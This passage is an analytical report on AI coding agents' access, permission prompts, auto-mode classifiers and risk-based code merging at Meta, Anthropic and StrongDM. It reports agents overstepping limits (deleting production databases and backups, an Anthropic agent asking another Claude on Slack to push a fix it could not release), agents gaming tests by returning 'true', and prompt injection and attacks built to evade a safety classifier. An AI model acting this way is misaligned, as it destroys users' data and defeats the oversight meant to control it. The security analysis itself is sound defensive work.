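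Even a 0.09% success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, 1,000 of them have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. A project would probably notice 1,000 strange bug reports, but an attacker could spread them over many projects. So a team still needs to ask what the agent could reach if an attack worked.

### Four cases of excess access

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that in December 2025 the company, which makes a coding agent, set up a GitHub workflow in which Claude analysed each new bug report. Any GitHub user could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it. The workflow only had permission to read the code and write to bug reports, but it shared temporary storage with the nightly release workflow, which held the keys for publishing Cline's software. An attacker could therefore use a bug report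 to reach those keys.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted one wrong key, and the management page it used to check its work didn't list the key that was still active. On 17 February somebody used that key to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program. The version stayed up for about eight hours. Cline considers the addition benign, but whoever held the key could have added something worse.

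This was possible because the agent could run commands while reading strangers' text, on a system connected to the release keys. A trusted employee could have had the same access fairly safely, because people don't carry out commands hidden in the bug reports they read. The long-lived publishing key was a risk whether a person or an agent used it. According to Cline's security advisory, which Miggo reproduces, GitHub now confirms the identity of the release workflow, so publishing no longer needs a permanent key.

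The second case is a dispute over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* summarises a Financial Times story in which unnamed employees blamed AI for at least two outages at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In one of them, Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that there had been only one such event, in December 2025, which briefly interrupted a tool that shows customers their cloud costs in one of AWS's 39 regions. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

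*Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, a weaker source from Cord Cutters News, adds that Kiro inherited an engineer's permissions, which were broader than intended and let it skip the usual approval by several people.

If so, Amazon is right that the role would have been unsafe for a person. But the agent may still have mattered, because a role with too many permissions can go unnoticed for years if the engineer who holds it would never think of deleting a live environment to fix a small problem. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which is sensible whether or not the agent mattered.

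*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) gives a second-hand account of an April 2026 incident at PocketOS. An agent working on a routine task found a key that someone had left in the code, used it to reach the production database, and deleted the database along with its backups. This access was plainly unsafe for people as well, since any developer with a copy of the code could have deleted both the database and its backups.

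In some incidents from Anthropic's internal log, Claude used more ordinary access. It deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Production access deserves care for anybody, but engineers need GitHub tokens to work, and many can delete branches. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the model tries to help but goes further than the user wanted.

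These four cases suggest that two different fixes are necessary. Applying the existing rules properly would have prevented the damage at PocketOS and probably at Amazon. For Cline's bug reports and Anthropic's branches, a team would have to give the agent less access than it would give a trusted colleague doing the same job. Four cases are too few to estimate how often agents misuse their access, and companies presumably keep many incidents private.

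### Narrower access and what it costs

NIST recommends giving every agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, so that logs distinguish the agent's actions from the operator's. GitHub gives each agent session an identifier in its audit log, so an investigator can collect the recorded actions from one session. Somebody has to register each agent, decide what it may do and remove it afterwards, which is harder when developers run agents on their own computers. A separate identity does not by itself limit what an agent can do, because the agent's account can still have administrator rights.

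Short-lived, narrow tokens limit the damage. The shop could issue one that allows changes to a single repository for an hour, so a thief who found it the next day could not use it. NIST also recommends methods that tie a token to a secret held by the program using it, which makes a copied token useless on its own. These measures require more setup and cause more interruptions. An agent that works overnight needs a service to renew its tokens, and it will fail partway through if the task needs access that nobody listed.

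Giving an agent a narrow token does little good if it can also find a broader one, and coding tools can leave new credentials in a repository. Claude Code, for example, lets a developer approve a command and choose not to be asked again. It then saves the command, which can contain a password. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 different secrets exposed this way in 1,994 public repositories, including database passwords and API keys.

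A sandbox is an environment where an agent can run commands without reaching the rest of the computer. GitHub recommends running agents on a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer that is destroyed after each job, so nothing an agent leaves behind can affect the next one. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* says that Copilot's cloud agent can reach only the repository it is working on and makes its changes on a separate branch.

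Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the developer's own machine breaks the isolation. The agent fixing the shop's refund button could run the tests in a sandbox, but it couldn't try a refund on the payment company's test server unless somebody allowed the connection.

That connection is usually an entry on a network allowlist, which specifies the outside addresses an agent may contact. GitHub turns on an allowlist by default for Copilot's cloud agent. It includes public package sites, because most projects can't build without them. An agent with this restriction can't look up an unfamiliar error on the web, which will sometimes make its work worse.

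An allowlist also permits harmful uses of an approved site. Sending code to the team's private GitHub repository is routine, but sending it to a public one leaks it, so Anthropic's newer checks look at the destination first. Some controls are weaker than their names suggest. GitHub warns that its list of approved outside tools for agents matches only the tools' names, that people can bypass it, and that it doesn't apply to the cloud agent.

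Read-only access prevents an agent from doing direct damage, but the agent can still leak secrets if it can send messages. It also leaves the developer to make every change by hand, so few people would want it for a coding agent except while investigating a problem. A more practical default is to let the agent edit files in its own project, where version control can undo a mistake, and require permission for anything outside it.

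Keeping agents out of production is probably the restriction with the clearest benefit. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test database and wiped it. Backups restored only part of the data. If the agent's credentials had given it access only to the test database, the same mistake would have been harmless. The restriction makes repairs harder when an online shop fails in production and nobody can reproduce the problem elsewhere. While orders are failing, a developer has to copy the relevant logs to the agent and remove customers' details from them.

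### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance on agents is recent and still fairly general. In February, NIST published a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asking companies how to identify agents and control what they may do. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, it finalised guidelines on protecting both people's and agents' tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026), and in October it published a post on design principles for agent identity. NIST's position so far is that most of the necessary standards already exist and that companies are repeating old mistakes in a hurry to deploy agents.

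OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, adds a principle of "least agency" in its 2026 list for AI agents. Aikido explains this as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. Least privilege would cover whether the shop's agent may delete test data, while least agency would also cover whether it may decide to do so without checking with anyone.

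The same list includes identity and privilege abuse as a separate risk. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* gives examples that have few equivalents among human staff, such as a coordinating agent that passes its full access to a helper with one small job, or an agent that stores credentials from one session and misuses them in a later one.

The strictest advice comes from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, whose joint guidance CISA (2026) announced in May. As *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, organisations should never give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk tasks. Many companies already use agents well beyond these limits if writing payment code counts as high-risk. An agent that writes such code in a sandbox without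 customer data, and leaves the release to people, arguably meets the restriction on access but not the one on tasks.

### Approval before CI runs

GitHub gives up some speed for safety by treating Copilot's agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project. When the agent opens a pull request or adds to one, the automated workflows don't start until a person approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that workflows may have access to tokens and secrets. Running them on unreviewed code could expose those secrets.

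The delay slows an agent more than a person, because agents work by trying something, reading the test results and trying again. If the refund fix takes five attempts and the developer needs an hour to notice each request for approval, the agent waits five hours to run what may be a few minutes of tests.

In March 2026, GitHub therefore let administrators switch the approval off for a repository, while leaving it on by default. Switching it off is reasonable where the workflows only run tests and hold no secrets, but much riskier where they can publish a release. A team can reduce the risk by moving its secrets into a GitHub environment, which can require a person's approval before a job continues. But the separation has to be complete. Cline's bug-report workflow held no publishing keys, but the storage it shared with the release workflow still exposed them.

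### Permission prompts

Agents that run on a developer's computer have usually relied on a similar approval click. By default, Claude Code used to ask before each command or file change. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in August it reported 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic tested more directly whether people read requests by hiring 1,053 people for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with complacency or fatigue.

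The participants weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers are probably more careful with their own files. But even if they were three times as careful, they would still approve most dangerous commands. Many also choose to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about a command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off.

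*Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, as an option in March, and in August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. A second model, the classifier, checks each action that could do real damage. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

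The classifier flags anything doubtful with a fast filter, then re-examines the flagged items with a slower check. Anthropic published error rates for the March version.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode bearable to use, since developers would soon turn off a check that blocked one harmless action in twelve, but it lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions as the first stage alone. The 17% miss rate is rough because it comes from only 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the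 branch's history.

In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to participants. People refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so also asking a person would have stopped very few more. On these figures, agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode as under manual approval before more got through. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and deliberate attacks get through more often than accidental dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

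Evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because the two groups of users may have been doing different work and a model graded the harm.

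Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production themselves. This can work only if approval requests are rare enough for people to read them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, so he can check what it writes before anyone else sees it.

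People also seem to pay more attention when they review a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they at least show that users read the plans. NIST mentions a similar idea, in which a person approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions in advance. For the refund button, the plan might be to change one function, run the tests and leave the live payment account alone. The developer could read that in a few seconds, and the team could then issue a token that allows only those steps.

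## Merging by risk instead of reviewing everything

Claude Code's auto mode asks a person about only a few of an agent's commands, and some companies now merge code in a similar way. Software estimates how risky each change is, merges the safest ones without human review, and sends the rest to reviewers. The company no longer requires someone other than the author to read every change, and hopes reviewers will have more time for the changes that could do real damage.

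### How Meta decides what to merge

The fullest public account of such a system is *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Meta employees. It describes RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Meta calls a whole pull request a "diff", a word other teams use for the changed lines alone.

Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. Over one year, the length of changes merged by people rose 105.9% and the number of changes each developer submitted per month rose 51%, which together imply roughly three times as much code per developer. Meta attributes over 80% of the growth to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

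RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Some programs make mechanical edits without AI, such as updating every use of a renamed function. Once people have vetted such a program, its changes merge with no individual review, even by an AI. A language model's edits can vary from file to file, so RADAR examines each one.

The most detailed rules cover RACER, Meta's coding agent for routine maintenance. RACER works from "runbooks", which are prepared instructions for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. It was merging about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study, 59% of them without human revision. A RACER change has to pass through these steps to merge without a person:

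1. Track record. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook's changes must have caused no production incidents, and people must have rejected or reverted few of them. Meta also bars runbooks whose names contain certain words, such as "test", so that RACER doesn't alter the testing system unsupervised.
2. Excluded code. Open-source code goes to people, as does code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting.
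3. Risk score. A machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. By default only the safest 20% of changes qualify, but the limit is 50% for runbooks with a strong safety record.
4. AI review. A language model reads the change and looks for safe signs, such as pure reformatting, and risky ones, such as a logic error or a security flaw. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe, and a single risky sign sends the change to a person.
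5. Final checks. Automated checks that don't involve a language model must also pass.
6. Daily cap. Each runbook can merge only a limited number of changes a day, from 10 to 2,000.
7. Delay. The change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

Two of these steps may be weaker than they look. The model assigns the 8 out of 10 rating itself, and Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with that rating turn out to be safe. They also don't report how often anybody uses the delay to object, and the delay adds no protection if nobody looks at the waiting changes.

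Changes that people write follow different rules. The author needs a suitable job and a team on call to deal with problems, and by default only the safest 5% of changes qualify. A qualifying change can merge immediately, and a person reviews it afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, it needs no review, though the author can still wait for one.

Meta can give its agent a looser limit than its engineers because a runbook does the same narrow job hundreds of times, so Meta can check how the earlier changes turned out. An agent asked to fix the shop's refund button has no comparable record. Departments can also set their own limits. One has relaxed its limit for bots so far that the risk score no longer filters their changes, which leaves more to the AI reviewer.

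### What Meta's results can and can't establish

| Measure | RADAR's result |
| --- | --- |
| Changes reviewed | 535,290 |
| Changes merged | 331,720 |
| Revert rate | One third of the rate for other changes |
| Production incident rate | One fiftieth of the rate for other changes |
| Median time waiting for and undergoing review | 35% shorter than with human review |
| Median time from submission to close | "Over 330% reduction" |

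The last figure can't be literal, because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. It may mean that changes with human review took 3.3 or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of 70% or 77%.

RADAR picks the safest changes, so the revert and incident rates don't show that human review was unnecessary. Deleting an unused function will rarely cause an outage, whether or not anyone reads the change. In an illustration by Adams and colleagues, a risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 out of 1,000 changes cause incidents, the 100 flagged changes include 6 of them, a rate of 6%, and the other 900 include 4, a rate of 0.44%. The flagged changes are then 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, even if both groups are reviewed the same way.

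RADAR combines its score with several other filters, so selecting safer changes could by itself plausibly produce a fiftyfold difference in incident rates. For example, if the filters put 98% of incident-causing changes in the riskier half, the safer half would have one forty-ninth of the riskier half's incident rate, even if people reviewed every change.

The comparison also makes RADAR look better as it merges more changes. In the example, the average change has a 1% chance of causing an incident. If RADAR merges the 900 safer ones, the 100 left for people average a 6% chance, so the gap looks large even though no change has become safer. The total number of incidents at Meta would be a better measure, but Adams and colleagues don't report it.

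The two rates cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that it didn't merge. Some of those presumably went through human review, and others may never have merged. If none of them merged, the rates for merged changes could be up to 61% higher than reported. Even then, they would be well below the rates for other changes, but the reported rates don't cleanly measure what happens when no human reviews the code.

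According to a footnote, experts examined all the production incidents and none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This probably means the experts thought a reviewer would have missed every one. But it could also mean only that no reviewer did catch them, which would be unsurprising if nobody reviewed the changes. The first reading would be evidence for RADAR, since people looking back at a bug tend to overestimate how easy it was to spot. That evidence would still rest on the judgement of Meta's own experts, perhaps about very few incidents.

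Meta also loosened the risk limit during the rollout, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that safety held steady, but they don't give separate rates for before and after Meta raised the limit, so the newly admitted quarter could be riskier than the first without the overall rates showing it. The limit is also a percentile, so if Meta recalculates the ranking as its code changes, half of all changes will still qualify even if agents make every change riskier.

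A randomised test would remove the selection problem. Meta could take the changes that RADAR is ready to merge and send a random half to a human reviewer first. Both groups would start out equally safe, so any later difference beyond chance would come from the review. Meta has already run a trial of this kind on its riskiest changes, to test an extra reviewer and a warning.

The test would require fewer changes to detect a difference in reverts than in incidents. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers revert 1% of unreviewed changes and that human review would halve this rate. Meta would need about 4,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one unreviewed change in 10,000 causes an incident and review would halve that rate too, Meta would need about 470,000 in each group, more than RADAR has merged so far. Meta could get a quicker answer by counting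 the real faults that reviewers find in the half they read.

Such a trial could also test what the team still knows about its code. Adams and colleagues mention a network analysis suggesting that RADAR currently causes little loss of shared knowledge at Meta, but they don't report its numbers. They expect the balance may shift as automation covers more changes.

### Tens of thousands of merges a day at Anthropic

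RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes in a day, and Anthropic, a much smaller company, now works on a similar scale. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure looks like a peak. In a post with the same title that reproduces the company's chart, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes about 17,000 merges a day in early September, with a high of 30,401 on 9 September.

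This volume overwhelmed Git, the standard system for storing code and its history. Git normally gives every user a complete copy of the repository so that people can work offline. Anthropic's main branch has almost 100 GB of history, and its automated tests fetch the code about 25 million times a day. According to *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026), the company was at one point running several hundred internal mirrors of the repository. Seven people then built a replacement called Scion, along with a new review tool called Antique, and moved the company to them in five months. Scion is designed for users who are always online, mostly agents, so they don't need the whole history.

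Scion lets Anthropic store and test changes at this rate, but it doesn't make them quicker to read. At ten minutes each, reading 30,000 changes would take 625 people a full eight-hour day. The chart shows that merges drop at weekends, which surprised Steve Newman and suggests that people set the pace to some extent.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges and that several AI reviewers, each with a narrow job, check every pull request. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Some entire codebases require human approval. When Claude approves a change elsewhere, the system logs Claude's reasons, and people check a sample that favours riskier changes.

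Clinton doesn't say how much of the code falls into each group, how large the sample is, or how often sampling finds a bad approval, so we can't tell from this account how many of the 30,000 changes a person read.

More is public about Claude Code, which has its own repository. As Wang explains, a classifier decides whether each change needs approval from nobody, one person or two, though changes to some files always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Between June and September, merges more than doubled while the share that the team had to revert fell by over 40%. This is a good result, but if merges doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would still have risen by 20%. The figures also cover only this repository, not the rest of Anthropic's code.

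The team may have lost some understanding of its code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the codebase, and that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Many large human-written products were also too big for one person to know completely, so it is more useful to ask whether somebody knows each part, as the payments team knows the payment form.

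Anthropic gives its customers more cautious advice. In its *AI in the PR review loop*, the AI reviewer's findings neither approve nor block a change on their own, and a code owner still has to approve it. The difference may be reasonable, since few customers have Anthropic's monitoring or staff. A new AI reviewer at Anthropic starts in "shadow mode", where people have to approve its comments until they trust it. The security team also tests it by trying to get malicious changes past it, much as planted faults could test human reviewers.

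One incident suggests why a risk score can't replace every human decision. An Anthropic agent investigated failures and could write fixes, but it had no permission to release them. After a model upgrade, Clinton writes, the agent messaged another Claude on Slack without being told to and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate stopped this. A system that judged only the code might have approved the fix, which may have been good, even though the agent had found a way around a limit on what it could do.

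Results at other companies vary. Clinton reports that Intercom, which makes customer-service software, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, and that its releases doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Other improvements could have contributed to these results. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes a software company whose merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI began writing more than four fifths of its new code. Incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes, so the code apparently got no worse, but customers still had more incidents.

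### Catching mistakes after the merge

A team that reviews less before merging depends more on noticing mistakes afterwards and undoing them. On the Claude Code team, a new feature typically starts behind a flag, a switch that can turn it off without a new release. Anthropic's employees try it first, followed by users on the "latest" release channel and later those on "stable". The feature's author and the engineer on call watch for problems and turn off the flag or revert the change if they find one. Meta also releases changes in stages.

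Software can do some of the monitoring. The online shop could show a new payment form to 1% of its customers and compare their failed payments with everyone else's. If failures passed a set limit, the system would restore the old form automatically, within minutes and at any hour.

Trying a change on a small share of customers first works best for obvious faults. Suppose an online shop takes 10,000 payments a day and sends 100 of them through a new payment form. If the form breaks every payment, the first customer reveals the problem. If it breaks one payment in 1,000, a day's trial has less than a 10% chance of including even one failure. The shop could run the trial for longer or include more customers, but then a serious fault would do more harm before anyone stopped it.

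High volume makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. At 30,000 merges a day, about 1,250 other changes merge while a team monitors a new one for an hour. Reverting a faulty change could also break any later changes that depend on it. Feature flags help because the team can turn off one feature and leave the rest alone.

A revert also doesn't undo some harm, such as leaked customer data or records deleted without a backup. It can also bring back code that can't read the current data, for example if a database change has converted every order to a new format.

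A hidden vulnerability is an even bigger problem, because it may cause no failure for the monitoring to detect. If a change to the shop's account page lets a stranger look up other customers' addresses, the page still works normally for everyone else, and the team may learn of the flaw only after someone has exploited it. Meta's option of a human review after the merge helps a little, since somebody still reads the code, but the flaw is live in the meantime.

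The risk score probably has the same blind spot. Meta designed it mainly to predict production incidents, so it can't learn much from undiscovered vulnerabilities. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that incidents and reverts don't capture every kind of harm. RADAR's AI reviewer does look for security flaws, but AI reviewers still miss many bugs.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to predict from past incidents, which were presumably almost all accidents. An attacker who knows which changes merge without human review can disguise a harmful change as routine cleanup. Meta's requirement of a clean record gives some protection, but an attacker can take control of an agent that has one.

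A team should therefore sort changes by both how likely they are to fail and how much damage they could do. The shop could let corrections to its help pages merge automatically even if one in fifty contains a mistake, because the team can fix a wrong sentence in a minute. It should send changes that touch card numbers to a person even when they are scored as low risk. GitHub's path limits for Copilot's approvals already allow a crude version of this.

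In *Beyond Code Generation*, a review of research and company reports, Bhati (2026) argues that riskier changes should require more evidence. Bhati asks what independent evidence is left if one model writes a change and another approves it. A risky change might need tests that people wrote, a security scan, approval from the code's owner and a trial release, whereas a documentation change needs far less. GitLab plans a similar approach for its code-hosting platform in *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review*, rating each change's risk from low to critical. At first the rating won't decide who reviews the change.

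### Requiring a human reviewer or forbidding one

Some organisations reject sorting by risk and require a person to review every pull request. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from OWASP and from Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used version of Linux, require this for security and because a person needs to be responsible.

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* describes the problem behind the security argument, which is that many developers let agents work with the developer's full permissions and little oversight. The pull request review may then be the first time anyone looks at what the agent did.

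Defra, Britain's environment department, tells its developers to keep a human approval step between an AI model and anything that merges code, because no one can fully prevent prompt injection. That is a reason to keep human approval even for low-risk changes, since an instruction hidden in a bug report could lead the agent to disguise a harmful change as a harmless one. Defra also requires a second reviewer for security-critical code.

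StrongDM, a security software company, takes the opposite position. Its co-founder Justin McCarthy sets out two rules for its AI team: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) traces the idea to late 2024, when a new version of Claude 3.5 could work on code for long periods and improve it instead of accumulating errors.

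At first, the team's agents passed narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". The team responded with "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the codebase, where agents can't rewrite them to suit their code. An AI judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user.

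StrongDM also built working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Jira. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them, including failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services. McCarthy argues that building such copies was always possible but became affordable only once agents could write them. He presents the rules as constraints that push a team towards building this kind of system, which seems to be part of the reason for the ban on human work.

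StrongDM's method deals well with agents that rewrite their own tests, but it has other weaknesses. Like tests, scenarios catch only failures that somebody thought of, which is a particular problem for security flaws. An imitation can also share the code's mistake, as the mock payment server did with the 25p refund. And a high satisfaction score could hide a serious failure, since a login system that lets a stranger in on one run out of 100 would still score 99%.

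McCarthy gives no figures for defects or incidents, so we can't compare StrongDM's results with those of teams that review their code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach upends the way we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. Better scenarios wouldn't make it clear who is responsible when the software fails.

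Requiring human review of every change keeps a named person responsible, and it is probably practical for a project with a modest number of changes. The case for it is much weaker at the volumes Meta and Anthropic report. Reviewers who have to approve every deletion of unused code have less time to check changes to the payment form, and if a company receives more changes than its people can review, they may end up approving every change with very little review.
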